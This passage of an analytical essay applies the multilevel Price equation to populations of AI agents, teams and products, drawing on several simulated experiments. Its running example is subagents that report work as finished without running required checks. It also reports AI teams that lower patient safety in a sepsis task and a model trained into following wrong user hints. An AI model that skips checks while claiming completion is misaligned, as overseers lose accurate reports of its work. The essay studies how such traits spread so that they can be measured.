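This setup has two loops but only one level of selection, among the four learners. A second selection term would need several candidates competing inside each learner. Gradient descent in the inner loop has no competing candidates, so training counts as transmission in the Price equation. In Frank's hierarchical law, training can instead be written as M_g f_g, with a chosen step size in place of a variance.

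The difference affects how literally we can take Frank's comparison with group selection. His examples include the look-ahead optimizer, which takes several fast training steps and then moves a stored set of parameters part of the way towards the result. Frank likens this last move to selection and transmission between groups. The mathematical form matches, but with only one stored set of parameters there is no rival group, so an ordinary Price calculation would give zero for both selection terms.

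### Recovering fitness from a three-level population

Warrell and colleagues, whose theorems on conflict between levels we discussed earlier, used a genetic algorithm with real competition at every level. They tested whether someone could work out what selection favoured from the final population alone.

In the simulation, each individual was a route through five cities, and shorter routes had higher fitness. The 64 routes were divided into 16 groups of four, and the groups into four supergroups. At each of five time steps, one of the three levels reproduced, with a 25% chance of mutation. In one of the five simulated histories, average fitness generally rose at all three levels. In another, it rose at the two lower levels and fell at the top, and a third history appeared to show the opposite pattern.

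The task was to estimate the positions of the cities, which determine the fitness of every route. Warrell and colleagues compared three fitting methods:

- Variational optimization draws trial positions from a normal distribution and shifts the distribution towards those that fit best.
- A stochastic gradient method nudges all the positions at once in random directions and uses the change in fit to choose the next step.
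- Monte Carlo expectation maximization alternates between reconstructing the unseen earlier populations and re-estimating the positions.

Each method ran once with only forward simulations and once with half of them replaced by *coalescent* simulations, which start from the final population and work backwards to possible ancestors. The coalescent simulations appeared to help all three methods, probably because a forward simulation rarely ends near the observed population. Expectation maximization with coalescent simulations recovered the positions best.

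Warrell and colleagues made this small test easier by giving the methods the number of levels, the group size and the mutation rate. The test therefore does not show that the methods can discover how many levels a population has, a use the researchers suggest for later work.

Researchers could calculate three selection terms at every step from the simulation's full record. The final population shows how routes vary at each level but not which ancestors left more descendants, so it isn't enough on its own to calculate any of the terms. Researchers who have only the final population can estimate the missing fitnesses by fitting a model.

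### A market that replaces bankrupt agents

Experiments with language models usually have fewer levels. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) studied populations of 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

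Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, each wrong answer cost them 500 units, while in the other, mistakes were free but each token of output (a word or part of a word) cost one unit. When an agent went bankrupt, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and asked the language model to rewrite its prompt "with variation" for a new agent. Nobody told the agents about the payments, and they had no memory of earlier rounds.

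A third condition had no payments. The program removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. Each condition had ten runs, and the table shows the averages:

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer | New agents per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 19 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 49 |
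| Random replacement | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 48 |

The evolved prompts help explain the difference. Agents under the fine inherited instructions such as "Double-check your calculations", while those under the charge inherited "You are a silent calculator". Models do better at arithmetic when they write out their working, and across all 1,751 agents the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82.

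Accuracy collapsed in the second market, even though wrong answers earned exactly as much as right ones. In Sober's terms, there was selection *for* brevity and selection *of* inaccuracy. A Price equation for accuracy in that market would have a negative selection term.

Selection acts at only one level here, among the agents in a market, because the ten runs are replicates and do not compete. An agent's fitness for a round is zero if it goes bankrupt, and otherwise one plus the number of new agents that copy it. The selection term is the covariance between fitness and accuracy, and the transmission term comes from differences between the rewritten prompts and their originals.

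Random replacement gives a rough estimate of transmission because its selection term should average zero over many runs. Accuracy rose by 29 points under random replacement, with 48 new agents per run. If each rewriting had the same average effect under the fine, the 19 new agents there would account for about 11 of the 57 points gained. Under the charge, rewriting would have raised accuracy by about 29 points, so selection would have had to lower it by about 56 to produce the observed fall of 27.

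These estimates are rough, because rewriting a terse prompt may have a different effect from rewriting a careful one, and the rise under random replacement was not statistically significant. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute both changes under the charge and the rise in accuracy under the fine to selection. They do not attribute the rise in token use under the fine to selection, because it was not clearly larger than the rise under random replacement.

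Their prompts, transcripts and code are public, so a direct calculation is possible. The main difficulty is that each agent answers only one problem per round, so its accuracy is a noisy trait. Running every prompt on a large common set of problems would fix that.

We could also use the records to define a second level by ancestry, dividing selection into a part among founding lineages and a part within them. On average, the most successful founder's descendants made up 93% of the final agents under the charge, 47% under the fine and 32% under random replacement. In eight of the ten runs under the charge, only one lineage eventually remained, and all selection after that point was within it.

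### Selection at tables that share a risk

In the market, an agent's answer never affected another agent's payment. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studied a game in which everyone's outcome depends on the group. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe destroys all their remaining units with probability p. Each player's fair share is 2 units per round.

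Five language models played this game, both against copies of themselves and in mixed groups, which Huynh and colleagues call tables. The researchers then used the measured payoffs to calculate which model would take over if agents tended to copy others with higher payoffs, though no agent copied another during the games.

In a population of six agents, all playing at one table, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which usually contributed 2 units per round for nine rounds and nothing in the last. With p = 0.9, the tables that selection produced reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% when a model was picked at random. In a population of 30 agents who met at randomly drawn tables, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which nearly always contributed exactly its fair share.

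The two-level Price equation helps explain the switch. Suppose five players contribute 20 units each and the sixth contributes 18, leaving the pool 2 units short of the target. With p = 0.9, the sixth player can expect to keep 2.2 units and the others 2.0. If the sixth had also contributed 20, all six would have kept 20. Contributing less puts the sixth player 0.2 units ahead of the others in the group, but leaves every member about 18 units worse off.

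If the table is the whole population, that loss affects everyone and gives nobody an advantage. The variance among tables is zero, so the selection term among tables is zero as well. With N agents and random tables of six, the share of variance among tables is

(1/6) × (N − 6)/(N − 1)

The share of variance is 2.8% for seven agents, 4.8% for eight and 13.8% for 30. Huynh and colleagues found that the winner changes at seven or eight agents. A small share can be enough to change the winner because payoffs differ much more among tables than within them.

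Population size also affects how easily a rare model can take over by chance, so variance is only part of the explanation. The winners also changed when selection was weak or when one of the five models was left out.

The six-agent population therefore has one level of selection and the larger populations have two. Because the tables overlap, an agent can belong to several of them, which violates the requirement that every unit belong to exactly one higher-level unit. We can meet the requirement by treating each agent's appearance at a table as a separate unit. We could then calculate selection terms within and among tables from the payoffs and the copying rule, using the expected number of copies as fitness. Payoff alone is not fitness in the Price equation, because the chance of being copied does not rise in proportion to it.

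Huynh and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Celiktemel and others in which prompts evolved towards defection under individual selection but stayed cooperative under group selection.

### Users who copy successful assistants

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who choose an AI assistant and tell it to act either collectively or selfishly. Three language models wrote strategies for each attitude and translated them into short programs, which played the games. This let the researchers simulate thousands of generations without querying a language model for every move.

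In each generation, the simulation put the users into random groups of 4 or 64 until everyone had played in four games. Each user then compared payoffs with a random other user and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if the other had done better. Model and attitude each had a 0.25% chance of changing at random. Willis and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times for each game and group size, with 2,000 generations per run, and averaged the last 100 generations. They scaled welfare so that 0% is the worst possible total payoff and 100% is the best.

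| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection explains why the collective attitude survives in small groups in the first and third games. Random groups of four are more likely than groups of 64 to consist entirely of collective users, and such groups can do very well. In terms of the Price equation, about a quarter of the variance is between groups when groups have four members, compared with less than 2% when they have 64.

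That cannot fully explain the public-good game. In each round, a cooperator gives up one unit, which the game doubles and divides equally among the group. The slope of payoff on cooperation is therefore −1 within groups and +1 among them. If each player always cooperates or always defects, random groups of four give an overall slope of 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 = −0.5, so cooperation should decline there too.

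The programs, however, could react to what others did. The typical collective strategy from Claude or GPT was roughly to cooperate if at least one of three opponents had cooperated in the previous round, while Gemini's was closer to requiring all three. Such strategies can sustain cooperation with each other and stop contributing when others defect. This probably makes differences among groups larger and the disadvantage within groups smaller than the simple calculation assumes.

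The simulation has two levels of selection, users within groups and groups within the population, and its records could supply the selection terms for both levels in every generation. As with the overlapping tables, we would treat each user's four games as separate appearances. The result would also depend on which trait we track. The attitude label is copied perfectly apart from random changes, but the transmission term matters more if we track how often a program cooperates, because a user who copies someone's model and attitude receives a new program from the same set. A user can therefore succeed because of an unusually cooperative program without passing on that program's level of cooperation.

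The label can also leave out much of the behaviour. In the shared-resource game with groups of four, 41% of users ended up with Gemini and the selfish attitude, yet welfare was 91%.

### Teams that behave differently without selection

The average behaviour of AI agents can change without selection. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

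The instructions required a program to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient. No program could do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 patients, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents had to choose between safety and cost. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases their program caught.

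Teams chose less safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, their average safety score was 59 percentage points lower. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 with two less capable models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

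Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Team members were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Single agents outscored teams by an average of 24 points across the five models, but the gap shrank to 4 points after the researchers controlled for these three behaviours. The evidence was weaker in the news task, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

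This experiment involves no selection at any level, because no agent or team left more copies than another. Its results can still provide values for a transmission term. If a company replaced each of its single agents with one team running the same model, every original agent would have one successor, so fitness would not vary and the selection term would be zero. If the sepsis result applied, the average safety score would fall by 24 points, entirely through transmission.

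We could not expand that change into selection among the programmers, because the safety score belongs to the finished program and the individual programmers have no such scores to average. The arrangement of the team can also raise the score. When the manager wrote a safety document and put one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety, teams scored 32 points higher than ordinary teams, with the same model in every role.

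## Separating selection among subagents, agents, teams and products

In the experiments with language models, agents competed at two levels at most, but commercial systems can have more. A programming product may run several teams of agents, whose agents may hand parts of their work to subagents. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes such teams as language-model agents that coordinate by dividing tasks, specialising in roles and exchanging messages, and notes that several leading AI companies already offer them for programming.

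A *subagent* here is a fixed combination of model, instructions and tools that an agent uses for part of a task. Each agent belongs to a team, and each team to a product. If two agents use identical subagents, we count those subagents separately, so every subagent belongs to exactly one agent.

The trait is skipping a verification step. It equals 1 if a subagent reports its work as finished without running the checks it was told to run, and 0 if it runs them. Fitness is later use divided by present use. A subagent that handles 100 tasks this month and 140 next month has a fitness of 1.4.

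The Price equation doesn't require anything to reproduce, because the population shares in Price's derivation can be shares of the work done. A subagent that stays in service counts as its own descendant, and a new version that replaces it also counts as its descendant.

Fitness is better counted in tasks than in tokens. A subagent that skips its checks uses fewer tokens per task, so counting tokens would make skipping checks look like it lowers fitness. As in the earlier examples, all levels must use the same count, so we can't measure products by subscribers and subagents by tasks.

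### The four-level formula

With p for products, t for teams, a for agents and s for subagents, three substitutions give

**w̄Δz̄ = Cov(wₚ, zₚ) + E[Cov(wₜ, zₜ)] + E[Cov(wₐ, zₐ)] + E[Cov(wₛ, zₛ)] + E(wₛΔzₛ)**

The first covariance compares products. The next three compare teams in the same product, agents in the same team, and subagents of the same agent.

Consider two hypothetical products, P and Q. Each has two teams of two agents, and each agent has two subagents. All 16 subagents start with the same amount of work, and their fitness follows the rule

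w = 1.375 + 0.4(own trait) + 0.2(agent average) − 0.8(team average) − 1.0(product average)

We can imagine reasons for these numbers. Agents give more work to subagents that finish quickly, and teams give a little more to agents with quick subagents. But errors build up in a team that skips its checks, so the product sends that team less work. Customers also leave a product that makes many errors.

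| Team | First agent: traits (fitness) | Second agent: traits (fitness) | Team's fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, first | 1 (0.875), 1 (0.875) | 1 (0.775), 0 (0.375) | 0.725 |
| P, second | 1 (1.175), 0 (0.775) | 0 (0.675), 0 (0.675) | 0.825 |
| Q, first | 1 (1.55), 0 (1.15) | 0 (1.05), 0 (1.05) | 1.2 |
| Q, second | 0 (1.25), 0 (1.25) | 0 (1.25), 0 (1.25) | 1.25 |

Product P has an average trait value of 0.5 and a fitness of 0.775. Product Q has an average trait value of 0.125 and a fitness of 1.225. Five of the 16 subagents skip the check, so the overall average trait value is 0.3125. The overall average fitness is 1.

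| Level | Slope of fitness on trait | Variance component | Selection term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | −1.2 | 0.0352 | −0.0421875 |
| Teams within products | −0.2 | 0.0391 | −0.0078125 |
| Agents within teams | +0.6 | 0.0469 | +0.028125 |
| Subagents within agents | +0.4 | 0.0938 | +0.0375 |
| Total | | 0.2148 | +0.015625 |

The average trait rises from 0.3125 to 0.328125, even though selection among teams and among products lowers it. A direct count gives the same result: the fitnesses of the five subagents that skip the check add up to 5.25, and 5.25/16 is 0.328125. The slope among products is three times as steep as the slope among subagents, but only 16% of the variance lies among products.

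The trait becomes more common inside both products, rising from 50% to about 60% in P and from 12.5% to about 16% in Q. Someone who knew only the two products' sales would miss this, and might think the problem was correcting itself because customers were moving to the more careful product.

The negative term for products depends on customers noticing errors. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that in some kinds of work nobody can verify the results, or nobody does. If the coefficient for the product average were zero instead of −1.0, the slope among products would be −0.2 and the trait would rise by about 0.051, more than three times as much.

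A company could also try to remove the advantage that quick subagents have. If it succeeded, the trait would fall by 0.070, provided that the coefficients measure causes and average fitness stays at 1. Each slope is the sum of the coefficients for its own level and all lower levels, so changing the 0.4 to zero lowers every slope. Subtracting the subagent term from the total gives a fall of only 0.022 because it leaves the slopes at higher levels unchanged.

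### Model updates

Suppose that during the same month a developer updates the underlying model, and half of the copies that would have skipped the check now run it. If the update doesn't affect anyone's use, the selection terms stay the same. The transmission term is −0.328125/2, or about −0.164. This is about ten times the net effect of selection in magnitude, and the average trait falls to 0.164.

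An update may also affect fitness, since customers can respond to it before the month ends. It is therefore better to end one interval just before the release and start the next just after it. The first interval captures selection among the old versions, the change at the release is transmission, and the next interval captures selection among the new versions.

Whether training counts as transmission depends on what the smallest unit is. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats whole trained models as the organisms and compares training to an organism's development. Reproduction then means fine-tuning a model, training a successor, or distilling the model by training another one on its outputs.

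*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) applies the equation one level further down, to a population of prompt-output pairs. A reinforcement learning update changes the probabilities of outputs, and a pair's fitness is its new probability divided by its old one. Whether an output shows a trait such as flattery does not depend on which version of the model produced it, so the transmission term is zero and the whole change is selection among outputs.

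Soubki and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, which they trained on multiple-choice arithmetic for 100 updates. Each question came with a user's hint, and only correct answers earned a reward. To measure the hints' influence, they compared how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it and when the hint suggested a different wrong answer. The sum of the estimated selection terms closely matched the measured change in this influence. Models trained with hints that were right at least half of the time ended up following almost every wrong hint, although agreement itself was never rewarded.

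The same method could add a fifth level to our formula, for outputs within subagents. Suppose that a subagent skips its check in 90% of its outputs and an update lowers this to 45%. Outputs that skip the check have a fitness of 0.45/0.90 = 0.5, and the others have a fitness of 0.55/0.10 = 5.5. The covariance between fitness and skipping is 0.45 − 0.90 = −0.45, which accounts for all of the subagent's Δz.

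This expansion needs some initial variation. If a subagent skipped the check in every possible output, training would have no other outputs to favour, and selection among outputs could not change the trait. Replacing the model with a very different one causes a similar problem. The new model may often produce outputs that the old one almost never did, and a sample from the old model would then estimate the covariance poorly.

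Soubki and colleagues did not divide their selection term by level. Grouping their outputs by prompt would add nothing, because an update doesn't change how often each prompt occurs. Average fitness is therefore 1 for every prompt, and all selection is within prompts, as under soft selection. In deployed products, prompt frequencies can change, because a better answer can bring in more requests of the same kind.

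### One base model in several products

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond et al. (2025) expect many AI agents to run on a small number of similar models, because few organisations can afford to train the most advanced ones. The four-level formula still works in that case, since each deployed subagent belongs to one agent, one team and one product. But we cannot add the base model as a fifth level, because several products can share a model and one product can use several models.

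We can instead group the subagents by model. Suppose model M runs the first agent in each team, including its subagents, and model N runs the second. The subagents on M have an average trait value of 0.5 and an average fitness of 1.1125, and those on N have averages of 0.125 and 0.8875. Selection among models is therefore +0.021, while selection among products is −0.042. Both figures are correct, because they come from different groupings, and the terms in each grouping add up to +0.0156.

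Because each model does half of the work in each product, we can also put both groupings into one table:

| Source | Selection |
|---|---|
| Differences between products | −0.0422 |
| Differences between base models | +0.0211 |
| Particular combinations of product and model | +0.0023 |
| Subagents with the same product and model | +0.0344 |
| Total | +0.0156 |

The third row covers the differences among the four combinations that remain after we allow for the product and model averages. Real data will rarely be this balanced. If P relied mostly on M and Q mostly on N, the first two rows would overlap, and if each product used only one model of its own, no calculation could separate those two rows. The comparison of all the combinations would still be exact.

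Other parts of AI systems cross in the same way. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (Boudry, 2026) lists system prompts, full models and user prompts as levels at which developers already vary and select. But a system prompt can run on several models and a model can run many system prompts, so neither contains the other.

When a thousand agents share a model, one update may also change the trait in all of them at once. The transmission term is still exact, but it reflects one update rather than a thousand independent ones.

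Developers can also copy from one product to another. Suppose Q's developers replace the instructions of one subagent in Q's second team with those of a subagent in P that skips the check. The average trait then rises to 0.406 instead of 0.328. If the new subagent counts as a changed version of the old one, the extra 0.078 is transmission. If it counts as a descendant of the subagent in P, the transmission term is zero, but work done in Q counts as P's, and selection among products weakens from −0.042 to −0.013.

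Perhaps the new subagent should be linked to both ancestors, because it has Q's tools and P's instructions. With Borgstede's weighted links, each ancestor could get a weight of 0.5. The expected trait would then be 0.5, the average of 0 and 1, and the remaining 0.5 would count as deviation from the ancestors. The weights are a judgement about which parts of a subagent matter, and changing them changes the split.

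### Units that disappear or change by design

Some subagents exist for a single task. An agent writes the subagent's instructions, uses its answer and shuts it down. *The Theory of Strategic Evolution* (Vallier, 2025) calls such instances "transient workers" and treats the lineage that deploys them as the lasting unit.

If the agent keeps using the same instructions, we can treat those instructions as the subagent and track them over time, however briefly each copy runs. If it writes new instructions each time, there may be no sensible way to match this month's subagents to last month's. If there is none, the expansion has to stop at agents, and an agent's trait is the share of its calls that skip the check. Three selection terms remain, which in the example are −0.042 for products, −0.008 for teams and +0.028 for agents. The +0.0375 that was selection among subagents becomes part of the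 agents' transmission term, along with any other change in how agents write instructions.

Developers also redesign agents and teams. If a redesigned team takes over the old team's work, the difference between them counts as transmission. A team with no predecessor needs a separate term, such as the one used for immigrants. Developers may also put most of their effort into the teams whose use is growing fastest. Fitness then covaries with Δz, which creates the interaction discussed earlier.

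Deliberate choices can affect the selection terms too. A company may switch off an agent because it failed a safety test, or customers may stop using it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, compare breeder scenarios to the domestication of animals. They argue that AI systems under such control need not become selfish, but agree that systems that reproduced without human supervision could be dangerous.

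The nested equation gives the same number in both scenarios because it uses only the resulting fitness. But if the records show who caused each change in use, we can split fitness into parts. Covariances add, so

Cov(w, z) = Cov(w from customers, z) + Cov(w from developers, z)

If customers caused two thirds of the difference in fitness between P and Q, and developers caused the rest by moving work between them, the term for products would split into −0.028 from customers and −0.014 from developers. The term at every other level can be split in the same way. The split does not show what customers would have done if developers had not moved any work.

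### Too few products to compare

A market may have thousands of subagents but only a handful of products that compete for the same work. The product-level term of the Price equation describes exactly what happened even when there are only two products. But it gives little reason to expect the same result next time, because product Q may have won customers through a lower price or better advertising.

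We can see the problem by shuffling the fitnesses among the products. With two products there are two pairings of traits and fitnesses, and one of them gives a negative covariance, so a negative result would occur half of the time by chance. With four products there are 24 pairings, and the most negative would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Four is therefore the smallest number of products that could pass the usual 5% test, and only if their fitnesses ranked in exactly the reverse order of their traits.

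Adding subagents doesn't solve this. Pilgrim and colleagues faced a similar problem because agents in the same run inherited prompts from one another and were therefore alike, so they treated each run as a single data point. To test an effect of the product average, researchers would likewise need many products, or a company willing to change the trait in only some of its products.

The terms for teams, agents and subagents are less vulnerable if there are many of these units, but they can also mislead if all the units depend on the same model or the same program for distributing work.

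### Firms with human and AI members

Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, proposes a multilevel Price equation for firms in which people and AI agents work together. The trait is performance, π. Fitness stands for resources and influence, such as promotions and budgets for people, and deployment and computing power for AI agents. His equation sets w̄Δπ̄ equal to the sum of five terms:

- the covariance between fitness and performance among groups
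- the same covariance among the humans within each group
- the same covariance among the AI agents within each group
- the covariance between the humans' fitness and the AI agents' performance
- the covariance between the AI agents' fitness and the humans' performance

Harré presents the last two as a measure of how the success of people and AI agents depends on one another. We can check whether they belong in the equation by treating the humans and AI agents in a group as two subgroups. Let pₕ and pₐ be their shares of the group. The nested expansion gives

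**Cov(w, π) = pₕCovₕ(w, π) + pₐCovₐ(w, π) + pₕpₐ(w̄ₕ − w̄ₐ)(π̄ₕ − π̄ₐ)**

The last term compares the two types. For both fitness and performance, the humans' average differs from the group's average by pₐ times the gap between the types, and the AI agents' average differs by pₕ times the gap, in the opposite direction. Multiplying each type's fitness difference by its performance difference, weighting by the type's share and adding the results gives the product of the two gaps times pₕpₐ² + pₐpₕ², which equals pₕpₐ because the shares add up to 1.

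Harré's equation has no such term. It also gives the covariances among humans and among AI agents full weight, where the correct split multiplies them by the two shares. A small group shows the difference:

| Member | Performance | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| First human | 0 | 0.7 |
| Second human | 1 | 0.9 |
| First AI agent | 1 | 1.0 |
| Second AI agent | 2 | 1.4 |

Average fitness is 1. Average performance rises from 1 to (0 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 2.8)/4 = 1.175. In the correct split, selection among humans contributes 0.025 of this rise and selection among AI agents contributes 0.05. The other 0.10 arises because the AI agents perform better on average than the humans and gain influence as the humans lose it.

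In Harré's equation, the terms for humans and AI agents are 0.05 and 0.10. He calculates the cross-terms from every pair of a human and an AI agent. For each pair, he multiplies the difference between one member's fitness and the average for its type by the difference between the other's performance and the average for its type, then weights the product by how much the two work together. If everyone works equally with everyone else, both cross-terms are zero in any group, because differences from an average always add up to zero. The equation then gives a total of 0.15.

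If the first human works only with the first AI agent, and the second human only with the second, the cross-terms are 0.05 and 0.10 and the total is 0.30. With the opposite pairing, the total is zero. The change in average performance is 0.175 in all three cases, because the fitnesses and performances are the same. The cross-terms measure whether successful people work with good AI agents, which may be worth knowing, but they are not parts of the change in performance.

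The correct equation can still include the influence that Harré has in mind. If people who work with a good AI agent get promoted more often, their fitness is higher. This higher fitness affects the covariance among humans to the extent that good AI agents work with better or worse performers. Researchers could estimate the size of the influence by including the AI partner's performance in a regression of human fitness.

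The equation needs two more changes before it can be used on a real firm. It must weight groups by size, because Harré's equal weights give the wrong total when sizes differ, and it must include the transmission term, which he leaves out. He says that AI systems can change far faster than people, so that term may well be the largest. People and AI agents also need a common measure of fitness, such as the share of tasks each performs, because promotions and computing power have no common unit. Harré lists how to measure his cross-terms with real data as an open question.

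### Whether products and firms pass on their traits

A selection term covers one interval. For selection to build up a trait over many intervals, later units must also resemble earlier ones. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, argues that companies do not meet this requirement. They compete, go bankrupt and sometimes spin off new companies, but much of a company's character comes from its leaders, whom a spin-off cannot copy. If a company hardly resembles its ancestor of four generations earlier, any selection before that time has little or no effect on its present traits.

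He compares bankrupt companies to short-lived stars. Stars that last longer are more common in the night sky, but they do not pass on whatever made them last, so stars don't evolve complicated ways of lasting longer. In his view, people design the complex features of companies, and bankruptcy only sorts the companies slightly afterwards.

A simple model shows how much imperfect copying matters. Suppose that selection adds S to the average trait in every round, and that new units then keep only a fraction h of the average's distance from some baseline. The total gain approaches a limit of

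hS/(1 − h)

However long the process continues, the limit is one round's worth of selection with h = 0.5, nine rounds' worth with h = 0.9, and 99 with h = 0.99. In the Price equation, the transmission term grows until it cancels the selection term.

Parts of AI systems can have an h of almost exactly 1, because model weights and written instructions are files that computers can copy without error. Copying is less faithful when a language model rewrites the text. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. The share of factual questions GPT-3.5 could answer from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of about 6% per round. If a trait in a subagent's instructions faded at that rate, selection could build up about 16 rounds' worth of change. Newer models would probably lose less.

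Vallier takes a more favourable view of selection among AI systems. He describes lineages that control a budget, start and stop their own instances, and gain computing capacity when they earn a higher return on it. The average return changes at a rate equal to the variance in returns among lineages, plus a term for the effect of their changing shares on returns. The average never falls as long as this term is always smaller in size than the variance.

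Vallier extends the model to any number of levels, but he writes a separate equation for the average fitness at each level. His result therefore doesn't measure how much each level contributes to the change in a single trait, such as skipping checks, as the four-level formula does.

His lineages can grow without founding anything new, which partly answers Yudkowsky's objection. A product that gains customers keeps its code, instructions and staff, so it need not pass them on to an offspring product. But this kind of growth only changes the shares of existing products. If P and Q kept their fitnesses of 0.775 and 1.225, Q would have 91% of the work after five months. That would leave little variation for selection between them to act on, so somebody would have to supply new variants for the process to continue.

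Vallier assumes that new types are rare. That may suit a stable set of agents on one company's servers, but not products whose developers change them every few weeks. In its statement on the work of Müller and colleagues, the Hungarian research network HUN-REN emphasises that evolving AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for random mutations. Design can then produce complex features quickly, but this change belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation.

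Yudkowsky's argument seems right for whole firms and most products. Long-run selection is more plausible among subagents and agents because they can be copied exactly. But exact copying preserves what selection has achieved without creating variation, so selection among subagents is zero if every agent uses the same unmodified subagent.

A single round of selection can still have serious effects. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's post imagined self-replicating machines with a mechanism that stops them after a time. If one machine's mechanism failed, its descendants could multiply without limit, even though no complex new feature had evolved. Skipping a check is a similarly simple trait, and it can spread among subagents in a month if some already do it.

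### Records from real systems

No published study appears to use the Price equation to divide a change in the behaviour of real AI agents among several nested levels. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* contains a nested formula but does not apply it to populations of agents. Soubki and colleagues measured a real language model at one level. Neither Pilgrim and colleagues nor Willis and colleagues calculated the selection terms in their simulations.

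For a four-level analysis, a company would have to record the subagent, agent, team and product behind every task, and whether the subagent ran its check. It would also need a list linking each replaced unit to its successor. Much of this could come from ordinary activity logs, but someone would have to decide what counts as a successor.

One company's logs would usually cover only its own product. The owner of P could calculate selection among its teams, agents and subagents, and would find that the share of its work done without the check had risen from 50% to 60%. Without Q's records, it could not tell that the share across both products had risen by less than two percentage points.
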